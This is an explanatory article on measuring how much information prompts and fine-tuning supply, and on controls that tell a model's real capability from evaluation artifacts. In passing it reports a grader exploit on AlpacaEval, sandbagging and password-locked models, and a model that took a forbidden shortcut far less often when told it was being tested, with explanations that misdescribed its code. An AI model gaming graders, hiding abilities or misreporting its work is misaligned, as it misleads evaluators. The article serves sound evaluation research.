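An input can be short if it only elicits an ability the model already has, but to teach a task it must contain whatever information the model lacks. For example, the instruction "answer in one word" may bring out a model's knowledge of chemistry, but it is far too short to teach the model chemistry. Several groups of researchers have used this idea to measure how much an input supplied, mostly in bits.

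### How much a prompt can hold

Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, and choosing among N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so answering a four-choice question takes two bits. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each token in a prompt can convey at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits.

| Item | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Key to 100 four-choice questions | 100 × 2 | 200 |
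| Ten tokens | 10 × 15.6 | at most 156 |
| Twenty tokens | 20 × 15.6 | at most 312 |
| Five soft-prompt vectors of 768 32-bit numbers | 5 × 768 × 32 | at most 122,880 |

Even a short prompt could encode most of the answers to a small test. There are 2¹⁵⁶ possible ten-token prompts, too few to cover every possible answer key for 100 questions. But if each prompt made an untrained model guess afresh on the same 100 questions, the best prompt would get about 93 right. No real search could try that many prompts, and the best one would be useless on new questions.

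These figures are upper bounds on how much the input supplied, because many different prompts have the same effect on a model. For example, changing the last digits of a number in a soft prompt rarely changes the answer, but the bits in those digits are still counted.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much information an input vector can hold in practice. They froze several language models and, for each passage of text, optimized a single input vector to make the model reproduce it. They then calculated how many bits of uncertainty about the passage the vector removed, which excludes whatever the model could have predicted without the vector. For Pythia-160M, whose vectors have 768 numbers, the average was between 378 and 501 bits, depending on the kind of text, or about 2% of the 24,576 bits in 768 32-bit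 numbers.

The larger Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a book from one vector, but only 792 tokens of random words. The vector supplied similar amounts of information in both cases, 4,866 and 4,541 bits on average, but more of the book fitted because the model could predict much of it. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, so five vectors for Pythia-160M might hold 2,000 to 2,500 bits. This is far below the ceiling of 122,880 bits but enough for the answer key to 1,000 four-choice questions. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a follow-up study, found that the frozen model decoding the vector limits this capacity.

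Readable prompts contain less information than their token counts suggest, because most token sequences make no sense. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) first treats all possible prompts as equally likely, then uses a language model's probabilities instead. A prompt with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so an expected phrase takes fewer bits than a strange one.

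*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) applied this measure to prompts for detecting hate speech. If its figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, "Does this input contain hate speech?" takes 57 bits by itself and 39 bits after a sentence describing the task. After the same description, "Is this hate speech?" takes 25 bits, and a much longer prompt that lists religion, ethnicity and other characteristics takes 120. The shorter of these last two prompts also had a lower test error rate, 11.2% compared with 14.1%.

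### Information used in choosing a prompt

The choice among prompts also conveys information, some of it about luck. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a limit on how far a choice can inflate a result. For test scores, it says

expected inflation ≤ σ · √(2I)

Inflation is the chosen prompt's reported score minus its true average score. σ measures how much each score varies by chance. I is the mutual information between the choice and the scores, or roughly how much the choice depends on the chance errors in them. In the formula, I is in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

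Choosing one of 40 prompts conveys at most log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits, or 3.69 nats. On a test of 100 questions, σ is at most 5 percentage points, its value when the model gets half of the questions right. Expected inflation is therefore at most 5 × √(2 × 3.69) ≈ 13.6 points, above the 9.4 points that a guessing model gains from the best of 40 prompts. If the evaluator chooses the prompt using separate questions, the choice contains no information about luck on the test, so I and the expected inflation are both zero.

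The limit also covers searches in which each step depends on earlier scores, but the evaluator then has to count every prompt the search could have ended with, not only those it tried. Suppose an optimizer runs for ten rounds, each time rewriting the current prompt in two fixed ways and keeping the better version. It tries only 20 prompts but could have ended with any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so its choice can convey 10 bits. The limit is then 18.6 points, compared with 12.2 for a fixed list of 20. If the optimizer can choose any ten tokens, the limit is about 74 points, which is hardly any protection.

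This result limits how much a lucky choice of prompt can contribute, but not how much the prompt's contents can. If all 40 prompts contain the same table of conversion factors, choosing among them still conveys no more than 5.3 bits, while the table supplies far more. The evaluator therefore has to measure the prompt's contents separately.

### The shortest input that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define how much help a model needs as

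C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T using the weights θ

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. If C(T, δ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score without the model, the model's own contribution is

C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

No general method can find the shortest program, but the length of any working program is an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. The researchers can therefore estimate how much help the model needs. They do not estimate the model's own contribution, because that would also require the shortest program that does the task without a pretrained model.

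They compressed each prompt using the model's own predictions, so wording that the model expected added few bits. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, their three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%, and a program that size is too small to contain a course in arithmetic and English. The smaller Olmo3-7B never scored above 1.1% with random weights, compared with 67.6% after pretraining.

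The amount of help depends on the target score. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best result on GSM8K. After post-training, the later stage that prepares a model for use, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. This may be partly because the post-training data included the GSM8K training problems.

Nordby counts soft-prompt vectors instead of bits. The conditional distance between a model and a task is the fewest vectors needed to bring the model's loss down to a chosen target. A loss of 3 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 0.7 means about 50%. The table shows the losses of a model with 70 million weights.

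| Vectors | Ordinary text | Repeating one token | Repeating nine tokens | Chess games | Finding a path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.41 | 19.1 | 13.3 | 2.99 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3.43 | 1.81 | 6.42 | 1.95 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 3.42 | 0.0004 | 2.37 | 1.55 | 0.761 |
| 16 | 3.42 | 0.0002 | 1.16 | 1.31 | 0.678 |
| 64 | 3.41 | 0 | 0.005 | 1.11 | 0.638 |

With a target loss of 2, the distance to repeating one token is one vector, and the distance to repeating the nine-token phrase is between 5 and 16 vectors. Soft prompts did not help with ordinary text, as Nordby expected, because training had already optimized the model for that task.

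In chess, adding vectors to the prompt kept lowering the loss up to about 512 vectors, yet even the best model struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the vectors may have combined parts of the model's existing machinery to improve surface features such as the format of the moves. A model can therefore be much closer to a low loss than to playing chess.

The chess and pathfinding vectors also contained hints. A small network calculated them for each example from the players' ratings in chess and the number of wasted and invalid moves in pathfinding. The pathfinding hints describe the answer the model has to predict, so some of the improvement may have come from them.

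The measured distance also depends on the optimizer. On the pathfinding task, a model with 410 million weights had a higher loss with 64 vectors (0.588) than with 16 (0.544). A longer prompt should be able to do about as well as a shorter one, so the search probably stopped too early. Nordby had limited computing power and could not train most of the prompts until they stopped improving. A better search might shorten some of the distances.

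### Excess description length

Fine-tuning, like prompting, may elicit an ability or teach one. To measure what a model learns from fine-tuning, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, imagine that Alice wants to send Bob a trained model. Both have the original model and the training procedure, but only Alice has the answers to the training questions. For each question, both use their current model to predict the answer. Alice sends the bits that Bob needs to work out the correct answer from this prediction, and both then train on that answer. An answer to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 10 bits at 0.1%. At the end, Bob has the same model as Alice.

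Some of these bits teach the model things that help with new questions, while others describe details that remain unpredictable. Excess description length, or EDL, subtracts the second part:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode answer i before the model trains on it, n is the number of answers, and L is the average number of bits needed to encode a new answer after training. If 100 answers take 300 bits in total and each new answer still takes 1 bit after training, the EDL is 200 bits. If the answers are random, the EDL is about zero, because memorizing them does not help the model predict new ones.

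One of the paper's toy models illustrates teaching with a task that involves 100 unrelated facts. Each question tests one of them at random. An answer takes 10 bits if the model hasn't learned the fact and zero bits if it has, and the model can learn a fact from a single example.

In a contrasting case, the model already contains the facts but has no information about which kind of answer is expected. For instance, the expected answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4" or "a simple addition problem". If eight kinds of answer are equally likely, the first example takes 3 bits to encode and identifies the right kind. The table gives the expected EDL in bits for both cases.

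| Training examples | Eliciting, total | Eliciting, per example | Teaching, total | Teaching, per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 268 | 2.68 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.015 | 598 | 2.99 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

The EDL per example falls from the start when training only elicits, but it can rise first when training teaches. After ten examples, the model still lacks at least 90 of the facts, so most new answers take as many bits to encode as before, and little of what Alice sent counts toward the EDL. The EDL per example peaks at about 180 examples and then falls, because most further examples repeat facts the model has learned.

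Donoway and colleagues propose using these patterns, together with the total EDL, to tell eliciting from teaching. *Bits That Count*, an experimental study of EDL, found that they do distinguish the two in real models. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance. The most convincing evidence comes from experiments that first taught a model the missing skill, such as multiplication in a different notation. This turned a teaching task into an eliciting task, which needed 10 to 100 times less information.

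EDL depends on the training procedure, because it counts the same information several times when a model learns slowly. The answer format can also distort EDL. A model usually learns the format quickly, so EDL per example may fall at first even when the task is new. An evaluator with only a few examples might mistake this for eliciting an existing capability. To reduce this problem, Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the answer tokens.

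### Abilities unlocked by a few numbers

Another approach limits how many of a model's parameters training may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper also led by Donoway, found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, so the rest of the information behind the improvement must already be in the model's other weights.

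Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained only 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits, about the size of an answer key for 100 four-choice questions. Training these numbers with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% with the same 13 numbers, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training also makes a model learn irrelevant details of the solutions, whereas the reward in reinforcement learning only indicates whether an answer worked. The size of the update needed therefore depends on the training method as well as on what the model already knew.

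The apparent gain also depends on the model's score before training. In another comparison in the same paper, the untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, which would leave a gain of only about 4 points. But its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised the average to 55.2%. Morris and colleagues think the model may mostly have learned to write longer solutions, which often improves accuracy. They also note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and that LLaMA models needed about ten times as many trained numbers to reach the same performance.

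### When length misleads

A short prompt can be very hard to find. A password of eight random lower-case letters for a password-locked model like those of Hofstätter and colleagues takes only 38 bits, but an outsider who has to guess it will need about 100 billion attempts on average, unless partly correct guesses also help. Vergara-Browne and colleagues likewise count the length of the finished program and not the work of finding it. An evaluator estimating misuse risk should therefore report separately how much work it takes to find the input.

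A model can also learn a whole task from a short rule. Suppose that a company's product codes are valid if their digits add up to a multiple of seven. A model that has never seen this rule can only guess, but it can check any code once the rule is explained in a sentence. One sentence is enough because the model already understands English and can add, but the rule itself was not in the weights. If 1,000 rules were equally plausible, the sentence supplies only about 10 bits. The written rules that GPT-6 Astra needed for its computer tasks were similar.

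Ten bits can matter a great deal. A chemist who knows everything about a process except which of 1,000 catalysts works is missing only about 10 bits. So when a short prompt succeeds, the model supplied most of the information, but it may still have lacked a piece the task required.

Conversely, the length of a long prompt can overstate how much help it gave the model, because much of the text may be redundant. According to Kuratov and colleagues, one earlier method compressed prompts up to 20 times with a negligible loss of performance. At that rate, 100 tokens could replace 2,000. The length of a prompt that works is only an upper limit on the help the model needed, so an evaluator should try to shorten a long prompt before concluding that it taught the model.

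## Controls that tell a capability from an artifact

A prompt's length limits how much information it can supply but does not show whether a score depended on that information. Evaluators can investigate this with controls, and which ones they need depends on what they want to claim.

### Three kinds of claim

An evaluator might claim that a model does something by default, that a user could get the model to do it, or that the model could do it but may be holding back.

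A claim about default behaviour applies to a particular setup, so the evaluator should use the prompts and tools that ordinary users have, rather than an optimized prompt that nobody uses. The evaluator should also specify which default they tested, because behaviour can differ between defaults. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where a system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without that prompt.

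To estimate what users could achieve with a model, a team of testers tries prompts, tools and perhaps fine-tuning. Its best result is a reasonable upper limit if it has at least as much skill, time and access as the users it represents. A well-funded team may outmatch a lone attacker, but not the combined efforts of everyone who might download an open model and share better methods. The estimate also goes out of date as methods improve. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the tests and add safeguards, which is much harder once the weights are public.

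If a model might be holding back, a skilled team of testers is not enough, because something in real use could bring out an ability that never appeared in testing. Evaluators can fine-tune the model on similar tasks to remove the underperformance, but this works only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks, training penalizes it for doing so, and the penalty changes its behaviour. For example, if an evaluator trains a model on five of ten tasks and tests it on the other five, training never penalizes a model that underperforms only on one of the test tasks. Human demonstrations may also fail to bring out a model's full ability if its best strategy is one that people would not use.

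Anthropic's report on Opus 5 separates default behaviour from ability. The released model refused when tested on running influence campaigns, which didn't show whether it could run one. A version trained only to be helpful fell well short of the ability needed to run such a campaign autonomously.

The harm an artifact does depends on what the score is used to support. A developer estimating an upper limit on risk can tolerate a somewhat inflated score, although the developer may restrict a harmless model as a result. An inflated score does more harm when an evaluator uses it to show that a model has an ability, to rank models, or to accuse a model of sandbagging.

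The evaluator should write down the claim before starting the search. Otherwise they may be tempted to redefine the ability afterwards as whatever the model managed to do. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance.

### Constant answers and automated graders

The easiest control to run gives the same answer to every question. On a multiple-choice test, it shows the score a model could get by always choosing the most common answer, but it can't detect any pattern that depends on the question.

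On an open-ended test, submitting the same answer to every question also checks the grader. Such an answer should score close to zero because it ignores the questions, but *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes one that beat every real model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular leaderboard. The benchmark has 805 instructions, and for each one a language model chooses between the submitted response and a response from GPT-4.

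Fixed texts containing self-praise or a request to be chosen won less than 1% of the comparisons. A text that imitated the layout of the grading form won 76.8%, because the grader confused the submission with the form. Zheng and colleagues then raised this to 86.5% by adding a string of characters, found by automated search, to the start of the text. The best verified model on the leaderboard won 57.5%.

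These figures include an adjustment for length, which AlpacaEval makes because graders tend to prefer long responses. The fixed text was short, so the adjustment inflated its win rate further, from 76.9% to 86.5%.

Keeping the test questions secret would not have prevented the exploit, because it targeted the grader, which stays the same when the questions change. The search used only ten instructions from a different, public collection, and the optimized answer still worked on AlpacaEval. Testing ordinary constant answers would not have exposed the problem either, since they had win rates below 1%. Evaluators therefore need to examine the grader separately, especially if the prompt search uses the grader's scores and can find its weaknesses by trial and error.

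The grader was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the 86.5% is a warning about automated grading, not an estimate of how easily a current grader can be fooled. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), still advises evaluators to compare a grader's decisions with human judgements on a representative sample. It also suggests using several graders, measuring how often they agree, and considering whether fixed rules could score the answers instead.

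Human checks can go wrong too. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of whether models cheat. A grader marked some runs as cheating. After skimming them, peralice at first suspected false alarms because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the code used different numbers from those the model had described, so the grader was right. A human check should therefore examine the work itself, not just the model's account of it.

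### Repeating the search without the supposed ability

A second control is a simple classifier, such as one that counts words, fitted to the development set and scored on the test questions. As with BERT's easy facts, a high score shows that patterns in the development set could explain the model's score, but not that the model lacks the ability. If the classifier does badly, other types are worth trying, because a subtler pattern may still explain the model's score.

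The evaluator can also repeat the prompt search on an untrained copy of the model. If the copy passes, the test requires nothing learned in training, but a failure may have technical causes, as it did with the untrained image networks. An untrained language model also cannot read a complete method written out in the prompt, so this control can miss the most obvious way a prompt can teach the task.

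A much weaker trained model is a useful control because it can follow simple written instructions. If the optimized prompt helps the weaker model as much as the stronger one, much of the improvement probably comes from what the prompt supplies, though both models may have the ability and need help to show it. Optimizing a new prompt for the weaker model is better than only reusing the stronger model's prompt, which may not suit it.

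A language model that writes the prompt can add its own knowledge to it. A strong chemistry model that optimizes a weaker model's prompt might include facts that the weaker model doesn't know and the development set doesn't contain. To test for this, the evaluator can ask the prompt-writing model to write a prompt from only a description of the task. If that prompt works as well as the optimized one, the development questions contributed little. The evaluator should then check whether the prompt contains facts or methods that the tested model lacks.

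Another control is to shuffle the correct answers among the development questions and repeat the search. This gives two useful scores:

- The score on the shuffled development questions shows how many arbitrary answers the search can fit. If the search reaches 60% on a large set of four-option questions, a high score on the original development questions means little.
- The score on test questions with their true answers shows how much of the gain remains when the search has no information about which answer belongs to which question. Whatever remains may come from a clearer format, a more common answer, the prompt writer's knowledge or luck.

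A gain that disappears when the answers are shuffled may still come from a prompt that elicits an ability the model already has, because the search needs correct answers to find such a prompt. Suppose one of 40 candidate prompts contains a password that unlocks a model but teaches it nothing about the task. With the true answers, that prompt's score stands out and the search selects it. With shuffled answers, every prompt scores about 25%, so the search can't identify the one with the password and the gain disappears.

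### Changing the questions

Testing on new questions exposes memorized answers and prompts that worked by luck, but not a prompt that supplies the method, a fault in the grader, or a shortcut that also works on the new questions.

The International Network recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets, with two to five questions for informal exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score. It calls tuning on the questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. These percentages are a rule of thumb and can leave too few questions for the final test. A quarter of a 200-question benchmark is 50 questions, and with that many, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

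Some organizations keep test questions secret from developers. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a US government programme in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on data the developers have not seen. The programme starts with tasks on quantum dots, genomics and video. Keeping the data secret reduces the chance that a model learned the test questions in training. But if the same people write the development and test questions by the same process, both sets can contain the same accidental clues.

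Evaluators should also use questions outside the range of the development set, such as questions that are longer, come from another source or use a different format. The untrained transformer that could tell odd from even only for the numbers in its prompt would fail this control.

Scores may fall on new questions because the questions are harder, so a lower score is not always a sign of an artifact. A person who can add three-digit numbers may make mistakes with ten digits. The evaluator should therefore run both the plain and the optimized prompt on the new questions. If the optimized prompt leads by 40 points on the original questions and by 35 on the new ones, it still helps, even if both scores have fallen. If its lead drops to 2 points, it probably relied on something specific to the original questions.

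The last control is to try the prompt on other tasks. If a prompt found for chemistry also raises scores in history, it probably fixed something general, such as the answer format or a habit of stopping too early. A prompt can also help with many tasks by supplying a general method, such as checking a solution by putting it back into the equation, which works across much of algebra. If the prompt helps only with chemistry, it may have taught the model some chemistry, or it may have acted as a password for a hidden chemistry ability. This control therefore shows how specific the prompt's help is, but not whether the model already had the ability. It also doesn't show that a model was sandbagging, since models that aren't sandbagging also improve on tasks they were not prompted or trained for.

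### Deciding which failures to fix

These controls mostly protect against scores that are too high. To avoid scores that are too low, the evaluator must also decide which failures to fix. METR published guidelines for this in 2024, mainly for models that work as agents, with tools and many steps. They divide failures into three groups:

| Failure | Example | On development tasks | On test tasks |
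|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The software cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it | Fix it and continue or rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it | Normally leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step and runs out of its token budget | Try to fix it without harming other tasks | Leave it, or treat it as spurious |

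A spurious failure has a fix that works for nearly all tasks, whereas in a trade-off, a fix for one task may cause failures on another. For example, telling the model to check less would save tokens on one task but could let errors through on others.

METR always counts bugs as spurious failures. For bad habits, it asks whether an attentive person without special knowledge could spot and correct the problem, and whether the problem recurs in the same direction. Always underestimating a task's difficulty is a spurious failure, but sometimes overestimating and sometimes underestimating it is probably a real one.

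METR treats missing knowledge similarly. Not knowing the current date counts as a spurious gap, because one sentence added to every prompt would fill it. A missing fact that matters for only one task counts as a real gap, so the evaluator should not supply it during the test. This is a workable way to separate acceptable help from teaching the answer, and trying the same prompt on other tasks can show which of the two a hint is.

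The evaluator keeps working on the development tasks until they have fixed all the spurious failures and dealt with every other major type of failure. They can also stop after addressing the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test is a sign of overfitting, especially if the model also fails in different ways on the two sets. Very uneven scores on a single task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, are another warning sign, because they may mean that lucky guesses can succeed.

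METR's guidelines are stricter about removing successes than about fixing failures. An evaluator may exclude a task for memorization only with specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations from a published solution. If a success looks spurious, METR recommends changing and rerunning the task only if it has a clear bug or a new human trial shows that it is easier than intended. These rules make it harder for a developer to lower a worrying score by dismissing successes, which suits METR's purpose of estimating what a model could do with moderate further effort. But an evaluator who wants to show that a model has an ability should examine successes as closely as failures.

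METR described these recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. It suggested trying the procedure first on a well-known model, and possibly on a password-locked one, where the lock should not affect the final score.

### What official guidance covers

European guidance concentrates on scores that are too low. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), has a chapter on the most advanced models. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting describe the Code as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. They expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

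Companies that sign up agree to use methods that limit accidental underestimates and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. They must at least match the elicitation skills of people likely to misuse the model, and the tools and software they expect customers to use with it. These requirements cover all three kinds of claim.

Under the Code, evaluators should also get adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should have enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the score. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

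The Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, which should rule out inflated scores too. But its appendix on evaluations does not require any of the controls described here, such as an untrained model or a simple classifier.

The International Network's guide warns that poor elicitation can miss an ability or overfit to the questions. It recommends that evaluators record every prompt change, the reason for it and its effect, along with the settings they discarded. Under the guide, all models' answers should be graded by the same standard, but prompts may differ between models when the aim is to find out what each can do. The guide does not cover how to interpret results, so it offers little help in deciding whether a high score came from the model or the prompt.

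National bodies give similar advice. The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends a suitable baseline, a pilot study and protection against leaked test data. The institute's researchers also report attempts that failed, which helps readers judge how many methods they tried. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes the agency's draft guide to automated benchmarks, which was published in January 2026 and open for comment until the end of March.

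### What developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers have disclosed about elicitation with what the European Code requires. Anthropic, for example, reported flexible token limits for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on hacking tests. For some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it reported pass@5, which counts a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

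Readers need to know the number of attempts, because it can change what a score means. A model that guesses independently on four-option questions would reach

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%

under pass@5. On questions that need long written answers, lucky guesses are much rarer. Pass@5 is also a sensible measure if the user can recognize a correct answer among five, but it overstates what a user can get if they cannot.

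Some reports include outside tests. Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has a section by METR on the model's capabilities, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure from the same system card: in 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal states linked an apparent awareness of being tested to something the model did. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

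In an environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, peralice found that Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single environment. It concerns cheating, not ability, but it shows that a sentence with no information about how to do a task can greatly change the result. Evaluators who make claims about default behaviour should therefore compare prompts with and without signs of a test.

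### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are invented. An evaluator wants to claim that a model can find security flaws in programs it has not seen before. Each question shows a short program with four marked lines, and the model must pick the line that contains the flaw. The evaluator has 400 development questions and 200 test questions. The model scores 30% on the test questions with a plain prompt and 70% with a prompt found by searching on the development questions.

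The evaluator runs the usual controls:

| Control | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 27 |
| Word-counting classifier fitted to the development set | 34 |
| Same search on an untrained copy | 26 |
| Same search with shuffled development answers | 33 |
| Optimized prompt on 200 fresh questions from the same supplier | 68 |

At this point, the claim looks well supported. The standard error on 200 questions is about 3 points, so luck cannot explain a 40-point rise. Neither a constant answer nor simple word patterns come close to 70%. The untrained copy fails, and the evaluator has checked that the numbers inside it stay in a usable range. The optimized prompt works almost as well on fresh questions.

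The evaluator then reads the two-page prompt and finds an instruction to look for the line whose variable names follow a different style from the others. The supplier had created the flaws by having a second programmer, who named variables differently, rewrite one line of each working program. The fresh questions contain the same clue because they came from the same supplier. The word-counting classifier did not detect this clue because it could not compare one line with another, and the untrained copy could not follow the instruction.

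The evaluator runs four more comparisons:

| Test | Plain prompt (%) | Optimized prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions, with all variable names in one style | 31 | 32 |
| 200 flaws left by the programs' original authors | 31 | 33 |
| Much weaker model on the test questions | 27 | 64 |
| Original model, predicting what a program will print | 58 | 57 |

A ten-line program that applies the naming rule also gets 66% on the test questions, so the evaluator withdraws the claim. The model can read code well enough to notice a change of style, but the 70% is not evidence that it can find security flaws.

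Missing 70% of the flaws does not show that the model cannot find them. The evaluator repeats the search on development questions with uniform variable names, and the new prompt tells the model to work out what a malicious user could enter and follow that input through the program. On another 200 flaws left by original authors, the model scores 30% with the plain prompt and 46% with the new one, a difference of more than three times its standard error. The weaker model scores only 28% with the new prompt, so following this method takes skill that the weaker model lacks.

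The evaluator can now claim that, with a prompt describing a general method, the model identifies the flawed line in 46% of such questions, where guessing would give 25%. This claim is smaller than the original, but the evidence supports it.

### Matching results to conclusions

No single control would have settled the invented case. The table lists common patterns of results and what an evaluator can conclude from each.

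| Pattern of results | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|
| A constant answer scores about as high as the model | The score is no evidence of the ability. Check the balance of answers and the grader. |
| The score is high on the development set but not on fresh questions | The prompt memorized answers or was a lucky choice. |
| A simple classifier fitted to the development set does about as well | Patterns in the questions are enough to explain the score. The model may still have the ability. |
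| An untrained model also passes after its own search | The test does not require anything learned in training. |
| Fresh questions succeed, but the prompt's advantage disappears on questions from another source | The prompt probably relies on something specific to the original questions. |
| The prompt contains the method and the model succeeds on varied new questions | The model can carry out the method when someone supplies it. |
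| A prompt with no information about the task raises scores on varied new questions, and a constant answer fails | The model already had the ability. The plain prompt failed to elicit it. |
| The score stays low with every prompt | This search did not find the ability. Fine-tuning or a better search might. |

Readers can check such a conclusion only if the evaluator reports enough detail. A report should include:

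- the claim, written before the search, and the kind of user it concerns
- the exact model version, the company that ran it, and its tools, reasoning settings and safeguards
- the full prompt, or an outline of its length and contents if publishing it would help people misuse the model
- how the evaluator found the prompt, including the model that wrote it, the search budget and the versions that were discarded
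- the source and number of the exploratory, development and test questions
- scores for the plain and optimized prompts, with their uncertainty and the number of attempts per question
- the result of every control, including any that weakened the claim, and a note of those not run
- how the evaluator counted refusals, bugs and badly formatted answers
- how often the grader agreed with careful human judgements
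- any signs that the model recognized the test, and whether they affected its behaviour
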